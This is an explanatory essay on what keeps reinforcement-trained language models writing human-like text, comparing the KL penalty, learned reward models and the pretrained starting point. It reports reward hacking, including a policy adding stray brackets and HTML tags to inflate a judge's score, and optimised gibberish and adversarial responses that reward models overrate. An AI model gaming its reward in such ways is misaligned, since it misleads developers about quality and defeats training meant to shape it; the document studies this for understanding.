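# Does the KL Penalty or the Learned Reward Keep Reinforcement-Trained Language Models Close to Human-Like Text?

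## What could keep a trained language model close to human-like text?

A large language model begins as a predictor of text. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the internet, until it gives high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the ones before. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but that is not quite the same as answering a question. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then adds an executive order, a gambling-law deadline and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

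Most of that further training is either imitation (supervised fine-tuning) or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Maximising a numerical reward does not in itself require human-like text. If a string of brackets earned the top score, reinforcement learning would make strings of brackets more probable, and something close to this has happened. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model on school arithmetic problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Without any restraint on training, the model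 began to produce surplus brackets and stray HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell. Yet most models that go through reinforcement learning still write recognisable human language. Something keeps them close to the kind of text the pretrained model would produce, and there is more than one candidate.

### The parts of the set-up

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it defines a probability distribution over responses, assigning each possible response y a probability π(y|x) equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the policy might assign 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 thinly over all other responses, including gibberish.

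The reference model, π₀, stays fixed while the policy changes. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model from just before reinforcement learning began. To see how far the policy has moved on a given answer, one compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it.

Rewards come from two main sources. For a request such as "explain opportunity cost" there is no answer key, so developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which of each pair they prefer, and train a network to predict the choice. This is a learned reward model. It gives each response a score r, and its training minimises a logistic loss on each pair:

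loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer the first response is σ(0) = 0.5. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance of that preference is about 0.88 and the loss is small. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

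A verifiable reward needs no such network, because a rule computes it. In Lambert's example, the model must sum all primes below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the rule runs unit tests, such as checking that fib(10) returns 55. The rule in the primes example ignores the working that leads up to the answer, so a response that ends in 77 earns a 1 whether its working is clear prose or gibberish.

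Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores a language model's outputs with a learned reward model, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores them with a rule. RLVR is the usual method for training reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

### The objective, and what β does

In words, the standard objective is the average reward minus β times the distance between the policy and the reference model. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

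J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average E runs over responses that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy writes things that the reference model considered unlikely. The subtracted term is the KL penalty.

On paper, even a fairly small KL coefficient β strongly discourages gibberish, because the penalty adds up token by token. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and the policy gives it probability 0.5 where the reference model gave it 0.005. The log ratio is log 100, about 4.6. Each time the policy writes that answer, the penalty is about 0.18 with β = 0.04, well below the reward, but 4.6 with β = 1. Now suppose the policy reliably writes a string of 100 random symbols, to each of which the reference model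 gave a probability of about 1 in 150. The log ratio is around 500, so even with β = 0.04 the penalty is about 20, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

A large penalty weight β keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one leaves it more room to increase reward. The objective's exact solution is the reference distribution reweighted towards high-reward responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says the penalty restrains movement in general and also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model had its training data and where the language is known to be decent. The reward model's training coverage and the quality of the language are separate reasons for staying in that region.

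Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when β = 0, the objective does not refer to the base model. Training still depends on the base model, however, because it starts from that model's weights.

### One training step

The most common algorithm for training reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

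The current policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*), and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question don't affect the update.

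A clipping rule limits the size of the update. With the common setting of 0.2, if a token in a good answer had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it, training stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.12. The policy then answers new questions, and the cycle repeats. The method is on-policy because the training text comes from the current policy rather than a fixed dataset.

The clipping rule and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping measures change from the version that wrote the current batch of answers, while the KL penalty measures change from the reference model. Many small updates can therefore take a policy far from the reference model without ever breaking the clipping rule. Clipping also often does nothing, because, as Lambert notes, many runs make only one update per batch, when the policy is still the version that wrote the answers. *DeepSeekMath* worked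 this way. Its GRPO training also used a learned reward model, with a KL coefficient of 0.04, so readers can't tell from the name GRPO alone what kind of reward a model had.

### Three candidate anchors

The KL penalty is the obvious candidate. Human-like text is what the reference model rates as probable, so leaving it costs reward.

The learned reward could also keep the model close to human-like text. People generally prefer answers they can read, so a reward model fitted to their choices should score readable answers higher, and a policy that maximises that score might stay with human-like text even without a KL penalty (β = 0). However, in the usual procedure, as Ackermann and colleagues describe it, both responses in a pair are samples from the initial model. Nearly all of the reward model's training text was therefore already fluent, so its score for a page of brackets is an extrapolation.

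The remaining candidate is the combination of the starting point and small on-policy updates, which is less visible because nobody adds it as a deliberate constraint. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy writes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to correct answers, noting that if the base model never samples one, it gets no reward signal and cannot improve. The same should hold for high-scoring gibberish, because a pretrained model almost never writes it and so the algorithm can almost never reinforce it. The regularization chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls such effects implicit regularization and reports evidence that on-policy training tends to find solutions near the original model. However, this mechanism does not pull a policy back once it has started to drift.

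(Developers have other devices too. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, mixed ordinary pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning stage. Lambert observes that most such extras appear in one generation of models and vanish in the next, whereas the KL penalty has lasted.)

### Why the history doesn't settle it

Comparing the language of the RLHF models of 2022 with that of the reasoning models of 2025 makes it hard to separate the effects of two of the three candidates, the KL penalty and the learned reward, because the later models were often trained without either. *DAPO* (2025), for example, drops the KL term and replaces the reward model with a correctness rule.

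The KL penalty was dropped because the learned reward was dropped. Liu and colleagues explain that RLHF needs the penalty because a learned reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, whereas a rule has no such limit and can be used without the penalty. Training runs also grew much longer over the same period, and the tasks shifted from conversation to mathematics and code. If the newer models write stranger text, any of these changes could be responsible. If they don't, that doesn't rule out an effect from any particular change.

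The argument from accurate rewards also addresses only part of the KL penalty's purpose. A rule that checks whether the answer is 77 stays accurate however far the policy moves from the starting model, but it doesn't check the quality of the language. Whether anything else preserves that quality is an empirical question.

What can separate the candidates is a comparison that changes one of them and keeps the other fixed. There are four combinations:

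| | Learned reward | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| **KL penalty on (β > 0)** | All three candidates present. Standard RLHF; *DeepSeekMath* | KL penalty and starting point. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 reasoning model |
| **KL penalty off (β = 0)** | Learned reward and starting point. Rare outside experiments | Starting point alone. *DAPO*; Liu and colleagues |

Training starts from a pretrained model in every cell. Removing that starting point wouldn't be useful, because a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. The bottom right cell comes closest to testing the starting point's effect, since it has neither a KL penalty nor a learned reward.

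Ackermann and colleagues trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family with and without the KL penalty, using both learned and rule-based rewards. With a learned reward on general instructions, the penalty helped. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the comparison answers 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it. With a rule-based reward on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the penalty made little difference or reduced accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% with it and 72.9% without, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% with it and 52.1% without. They also tested a language-model judge, which doesn't fit neatly into either category but resembles a learned reward because a fallible network produces the score. Under this judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty and fell to 1.9% without it.

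Liu and colleagues' reasoning predicts that pattern, since it implies that the penalty is useful when the model can exploit flaws in the reward. But there are exceptions. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty from one of the newer reasoning recipes easily led to training collapse, and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. With β that small, the correct answer in the arithmetic above would lose only about 0.0005 points, so it is hard to believe that the penalty prevented collapse by outweighing the reward for departures. The paper tentatively attributes the collapse to something particular to visual-spatial problems.

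### Four things an anchor might hold

The win rates and accuracy in these two sets of results measure how good the answers are, not directly how human-like the language is. A model could score well on both even if its prose had deteriorated badly, or score badly even if its prose were still flawless. "Close to human-like text" covers at least four properties.

Fluency is whether the text is well-formed in some human language. Entropy is how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and so how much its answers vary between samples. Legibility is how easily a human reader can follow the text. A chain of thought can be legible without being a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Behaviour is whether the answer is right, honest, or harmful.

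In practice, a model can lose one of these properties while keeping others. Lambert's list of ways that training goes wrong includes mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches wildly wrong answers, which is a failure of behaviour with fluency and legibility intact. It also includes switching between languages, where each sentence may be fluent but a reader who knows only one of the languages can't follow the text. Excessive special characters are a failure of fluency. Entropy can also vanish without any single answer showing it. Dymetman shows that a right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to a policy that always repeats one correct answer as to a policy that keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers.

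The KL divergence compares only probabilities, so it measures none of the four directly. If the reference model gave the word "not" a 1 in 100 chance at some point in a sentence, a policy that always writes it there reverses the sentence's meaning, but this adds the same 4.6 to the divergence as in the earlier example, a penalty of 0.18 points at β = 0.04.

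## What does the KL penalty hold in place, mathematically?

For any given reward and any β above zero, the penalised objective has exactly one optimal policy, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The formula shows which features of the reference model remain at the optimum and which ones the reward can overwrite, although real training often ends at a different policy.

### The best policy under the penalty

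Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. Both terms of the objective average over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Now build a new distribution out of the reference model. Multiply the probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), which is large when the reward is high, then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

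π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Put that into J and the reference model cancels:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π ‖ π*) is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

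Comparing two responses gets rid of Z as well:

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive most of their results from this one line. If two responses earn the same reward, their odds at the optimum equal their odds under the reference model, whatever β is. If the rewards differ, a small β greatly magnifies the effect on the odds. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

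Only differences in reward matter here, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### The same formula as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule takes a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π* has this form. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior.

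The appendix to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* gives an example in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Training becomes variational inference, which fits a manageable model (here the policy) to a posterior that nobody can compute in full.

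Korbak and colleagues think this explains why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. They also argue that RLHF succeeds because of its KL part rather than its reward maximisation. Their reason is that reward maximisation alone degenerates, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning.

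That strongly supports the KL penalty as the anchor, but it assumes the reward is sound evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and errors in the evidence carry over into the posterior. How much they distort it depends on β, which sets the weight of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a very weak one as treating the observation as absolute truth. With enough weight, mistaken evidence will override any prior probability that isn't exactly zero.

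### Four responses

Some made-up numbers show how this plays out. Suppose the reference model has only four possible responses to a question:

- A is readable and correct, with probability 0.30.
- B is correct but garbled, with probability 0.001.
- C is readable and wrong, with probability about 0.699.
- D is an exotic string that means nothing to a reader, with probability 10⁻¹².

The first rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and it counts D as wrong. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/0.1), about 22,000, multiplies the probabilities of both A and B. After rescaling, A has about 99.7%, B has 0.33% and C has 0.01%.

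The penalty has kept the odds between A and B at 300 to 1, both at β = 10 and at β = 0.0001. It has not pushed out the garbled answer, B, whose share has tripled from 0.1% to 0.33% because correct answers have taken over the probability that used to belong to C. At β = 0 nothing in the objective fixes the odds, so any split between A and B is optimal, including one that always gives the garbled answer.

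Now replace the rule with a learned reward model that scores A at 1, B at −1, C at 0 and D at 3. It ranks the ordinary responses sensibly and badly overrates the exotic string. The best policy depends heavily on β:

| Response | Reference probability | Learned score | Best policy, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: readable, correct | 0.30 | 1 | 54% | 99.8% | 0.0001% | 0 |
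| B: garbled, correct | 0.001 | −1 | 0.02% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| C: readable, wrong | about 0.699 | 0 | 46% | 0.01% | almost 0 | 0 |
| D: exotic string | 10⁻¹² | 3 | almost 0 | 0.16% | over 99.99% | 100% |

The learned reward alone is enough to suppress B, which loses to A even at β = 0, but only the penalty suppresses D. By the odds formula, D overtakes A when β falls below the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log probabilities, which is 2 / log(0.30/10⁻¹²) = 2/26.4, or about 0.076. The switch is abrupt, with D's probability rising from 19% at β = 0.08 to 90% at β = 0.07.

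A learned reward can remove ordinary garble that it was trained to score low, while the KL term guards against rare text that the reward model scores too highly. If D had scored 0.9 instead of 3, the best policy at β = 0 would have produced only A, which is monotonous but readable. The learned reward could keep text readable by itself only if no unreadable string outscored the best readable answer, and researchers have found gibberish that real reward models overrate.

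The penalty's protection is also limited, because it depends on the total reference probability of all overrated text, not the probability of any one string. If there were a thousand strings like D, each with reference probability 10⁻¹² and a score of 3, the exotic strings together would hold about 62% of the probability at β = 0.1.

Length matters even more. Six odd tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, are enough to give a probability of 10⁻¹². At β = 0.1, the string of 100 random symbols from the earlier arithmetic would need to outscore A by about 50 points, while a good answer with six odd tokens added to the end would need fewer than 3 extra points. The penalty is therefore strong against whole pages of gibberish but weak against a short, strange addition that raises the score.

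### Right-or-wrong rewards

Dymetman finds that with a right-or-wrong reward, infinitely many policies tie for the top score when there are two or more correct answers. The free choice between A and B at β = 0 is an example of this.

Any positive β breaks the tie. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In the example, the filtered model gives A 0.30/0.301 of the probability and B the rest. It has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of all the always-correct policies, −log 0.301, or 1.2.

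In theory, then, a tiny β differs sharply from none, but the difference may be hard to see in practice. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of log 1000, or 6.9, which is 5.7 more than the filtered model's, so it scores 5.7β lower on the objective. That gap is a large 0.57 points at β = 0.1, but only 0.0006 points at β = 0.0001, which the noise in a batch of zeros and ones could easily hide.

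Dymetman also shows that a value of β is hard to interpret by itself, because its effect depends on the reference model. For the optimal policy to be correct 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The first RLHF work on language models avoided this difficulty by setting a target for the KL divergence instead. As Lambert describes it, a controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Practitioners later went back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

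### Why training may end up somewhere else

All of this concerns the optimum, π*, which a trained network may not reach. According to Dymetman, the network may be unable to represent π*, and even if it can, gradient training may not find it.

Dymetman illustrates the first with a tiny language of three tokens and three-token sequences, where a sequence is correct if its last token matches its first. The policy sees only the previous token when choosing the next, so it cannot remember how the sequence began. The filtered model would spread its probability over nine correct sequences. With β = 0.2, the trained policy instead put 97% on the three sequences that repeat a single token (000, 111 and 222), and with β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. When he gave the policy a full memory, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly, training from the base model at small β still collapsed.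 Starting from a solution found at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the result depended on the path of training as well as its target.

Collapse isn't inevitable. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) ran GRPO on a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, and the policy kept both regions for every positive β they tried. They also note that developers rarely train real models to convergence, so a policy usually stays fairly close to its starting point with or without a penalty.

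The starting point also matters at β = 0. Any split of probability between A and B is then equally good, but training favors the response that starts out more probable. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per response and converts these numbers to probabilities with a softmax. The gradient on each logit is the response's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Under the correctness rule, that is about 0.21 for A and 0.0007 for B at the first step. A's logit rises 300 times as fast, so the readable answer pulls further ahead of the garbled one even without a penalty.

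The same mechanism reduces variety, since the most common correct answer also becomes more likely relative to other good ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL term only counteracts. The effect helps readability, provided that garbled correct answers start out rarer than readable ones.

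A policy that samples 64 answers per question would at first sample D about once in 16 billion questions. The optimal policy at β = 0 may put all its probability on D, but on-policy training is unlikely to jump there. It could still get there gradually if slightly odd answers score slightly better than normal ones and odder answers score better still.

Experiments confirm that the optimum does not reliably predict the policy that training produces. Ackermann and colleagues studied reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference model. If every round of training reached its optimum, k rounds at β would produce the same policy as a single round at β/k. (In the four-response example, two rounds at β = 0.1 would give the column for β = 0.05, where D has nearly all the probability.) In their RLHF runs, resets and a lower β did produce equivalent scores from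 the reward model. But the true reward, which the policy was not trained on, was significantly higher with resets, even though the two procedures have the same optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the related observation that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute, so training runs estimate it from responses just sampled from the policy.

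Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. For each sampled token, let ρ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's:

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½ (log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The estimator k1 comes directly from the definition. It is correct on average but very noisy, and it is often negative, although the true divergence never is. Adding ρ − 1, which averages to zero, gives k3, which is also correct on average and is never negative. In Schulman's test with two nearly identical bell curves, the standard deviation was 20 times the true divergence for k1 and 1.4 times for k3. The squared version, k2, is about as noisy as k3, but its average was off by 0.2% in that test and by 25% when the curves were further apart.

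An implementation can use the estimate in either of two places. It can subtract β times the estimate from the reward, which lowers the score of a strange answer. Or it can add the estimate to the training loss and let the software differentiate it, as GRPO does with k3.

These sound equivalent, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that they aren't. Changing the policy alters the KL divergence both by changing the log ratio on each text and by changing which texts the policy writes. Differentiating the estimate on a fixed set of samples picks up the change in the ratio and misses the change in what gets written. With k1, what remains averages to zero, so the code contains a penalty but the policy receives only noise. With k3, what remains is the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the two models swapped. (Oddly,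 k2 gives the right gradient in the loss despite its wrong value, as both Tang and Munos and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) work out.)

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried the combinations of k1 and k3 on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training them on competition mathematics with a correctness reward:

| Estimator | Where it goes | Right gradient on average? | Training |
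|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No (averages to zero) | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β tried |
| k3 | Loss | No (the swapped divergence) | Stable |

K1 in the reward produced better models than the other stable version. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for the Qwen model averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the averages were 16% and 4%. The result of comparing "KL" with "no KL" can therefore depend on a line of code that many papers don't discuss. A run with k1 in the loss has, on average, no penalty.

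The swapped divergence matters particularly for D. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is an average over text that the reference model writes, so it penalizes the policy for making that text unlikely but hardly penalizes it for adding text the reference model would never produce. Tang and Munos, and also GX-Chen and colleagues, give the best policy under this penalty as β π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal rewards, the odds between A and B are still 300 to 1. But with the learned scores and β = 0.1, D gets about 96% of the probability, compared with 0.16% under the standard penalty.

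That figure treats each response as a single token. In a real run, k3 in the loss is computed token by token on text the policy has written, and Tang and Munos point out that the result matches no standard divergence between whole responses. Shah and colleagues' stable runs provide no evidence about D, because their correctness rule left no overrated strings for the policy to find.

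## Do learned reward models give low scores to text that is not human-like?

Real reward models behave much like the imaginary one in the four-response example, which gave ordinary garble a low score and badly overrated one exotic string. They usually give nonsense low scores, but an optimiser can find nonsense that scores far above a good answer. Whether this makes the learned reward less able to keep a model's text human-like depends on how likely ordinary training is to find such nonsense.

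### Why odd text might score low

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which can already distinguish likely text from unlikely text. They replace its next-token output with a single number and train it further on preference pairs. If some of the original model's knowledge of language carries over into the score, human-like text will score higher even if no one designed the reward model to do this.

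Reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. On a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The next-word probabilities of the underlying Llama and Gemma models already differ in this way before any preference training. When the team trained their own reward models on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the families narrowed early on and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from the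 other two.

These experiments tested values rather than fluency. But if a typical preference dataset is too small to erase a bias towards one word, it is probably also too small to erase what the network has learned about fluent text.

An earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), measured something closer to fluency. It used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer. Common English words tended to score higher. The effect was significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Some of the effect arises because positive words are common. After a correction for sentiment, it remained in two models for "best" and eight for "worst". The paper suggests that the effect carried over from the pretrained models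 into the reward.

The same team searched for longer answers that a 2-billion-parameter reward model scored extremely high or low. The lowest-scoring answers they found, at about −17, were strings of programming fragments, as they should be if the learned reward keeps models close to human-like text. But the highest-scoring answer, at +9.7, was a warm, ungrammatical jumble about authentic love and beautiful imperfections that ended "Cheers friend!"

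### Why training doesn't guarantee it

Since nearly all preference pairs are fluent on both sides, training does little to fix the scores of other text. Suppose, as a simplification, that the reward model's score had two parts:

r = quality + b · fluency

If both responses in a pair are equally fluent, the fluency terms cancel in the score difference. The loss is then the same whether the fluency weight b is 5, 0 or −5, so training on such pairs gives no information about b. A real network has the same problem, even though it isn't a sum of two terms, because it can learn the weight of a property only from preference pairs that differ in it.

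In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed that preference data only loosely determines how reward models score bad text, since reordering the same data changed which bad responses got high scores. They trained two reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed that set the order of the examples. They then trained a language model, the attacker, to write responses that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored low. A third, larger reward model stood in for true human preference. For each of 128 test prompts, the attacker found a response that the first model scored above the average ordinary answer and the third scored about two standard deviations or more below it.

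Reward models sometimes give unfamiliar text low scores, which can help developers, but they can just as easily give it high ones. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, responses that were cut off at the length limit typically got low scores because the reward model had never been trained on unfinished reasoning.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for text that any reader would call nonsense but a reward model would score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They repeated the attack on a sister model built on Qwen.

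A language model writes an answer, a fixed table replaces its tokens with others, and the reward model scores the scrambled result. GRPO then trains the language model on that score with no KL penalty (β = 0). The team used two kinds of table. One shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other decodes one model family's token IDs with another family's vocabulary.

They evaluated eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared them with GPT-5's answers and with sequences of random tokens:

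| Text | Llama reward model: mean score | Beats GPT-5's answer | Qwen reward model: mean score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimised gibberish, other family's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Scores can be compared only within a column, since each reward model has its own scale. Taken literally, the 26-point lead in the bottom row under the Llama reward model implies a chance of about 4 in a trillion that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer.

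One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The optimised response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. The higher-scoring response contained programming fragments, which were the worst-scoring text that Christian and colleagues found on their small reward model.

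Both results can hold because typical non-language scores low, while the text the optimiser found later is extremely untypical. Both Skywork models give random tokens very low scores, and the scrambled text scored no better before optimisation. With the shuffled vocabulary, it averaged −18.15 on the Llama model, and only 9 of 800 responses beat GPT-5's. The average score of random strings is almost no guide to the highest score a string can reach, and reinforcement learning pushes towards high scores.

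When a policy's output is close to ordinary text, a lapse into nonsense usually lowers the learned reward, which pushes the policy back. But some strings very unlike ordinary text score higher than anything a person would write, and the reward model does nothing to keep a policy away from them once its output is close to them.

The KL penalty would cope with these strings easily, if the reference model gives them low probability. At 1 in 150 per token, the figure in the earlier arithmetic, a 2,048-token string has a log ratio of about 10,000. A coefficient of β = 0.003 would then cost the policy some 31 points, more than the 26-point lead. (The true cost could be much lower. The strings repeat themselves a great deal, and language models predict repetition well.)

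### Would ordinary training find it?

The gibberish study does not show that an RLHF policy would reach high-scoring nonsense. In the study, the model being trained started by producing ordinary sentences, but a fixed table scrambled them before the reward model scored them. The search therefore began with nonsense and moved toward higher-scoring nonsense. An RLHF policy starts with fluent answers and would have to get through low-scoring text first.

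That region may be wide. Zhang and colleagues scored truncated versions of some of their optimised responses, using the Llama reward model and the other family's vocabulary. The shortest versions had negative scores. The first 1,792 tokens averaged only about +7, below GPT-5's +17.48, and adding the last 256 tokens raised the score above +30. A policy that happened to produce most of such a string would still have scored worse than with a normal answer, so gradual improvement wouldn't easily lead it to the full string.

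Bukharin and colleagues attacked reward models without remapping. Their attacker started as an ordinary chat model, wrote its own tokens, and still found serious errors in three leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to texts without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. So a policy that starts from fluent English can still end up producing some kinds of broken text.

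Unlike an ordinary policy, however, this attacker received a higher reward when a second reward model gave its response a low score, which steered it towards text that was likely to be bad. The team also trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and used their outputs as attacks on the same reward models. Human judges counted only 18% to 24% of these as successful attacks. In the experiments with the stand-in for human preference, the over-trained policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. It is therefore hard to treat either attack as a forecast of RLHF, though both show what the learned reward alone would not penalize.

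### Milder drift

A policy is more likely to drift through small changes, such as a few typos, more padding, another bullet list or a word from another language. Reward models score these changes unevenly.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the examples in RewardBench, an earlier version of the standard test, in 28 ways. These include adding typos and odd spacing, translating sentences into Spanish and back five times, and appending empty phrases such as "and true is true". Most of the changes affect both responses in a pair equally. The benchmark therefore measures whether the reward model still ranks the better answer first when both contain typos, not whether typos lower the reward.

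All ten leading reward models lost accuracy when the text was changed, in many cases falling below chance under the harsher changes. On mathematics, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%. A reward model that the team trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on easy conversations, and from 70.6% to 54.1%, close to chance, on harder ones. If a policy's text degrades in these ways, its reward becomes a worse guide to which answers are good.

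Length is the best-known bias in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, about 184 words long, with correct answers of about 171 words and with correct answers padded to about 477. An older reward model preferred the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the length bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content rather than bias, and that the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

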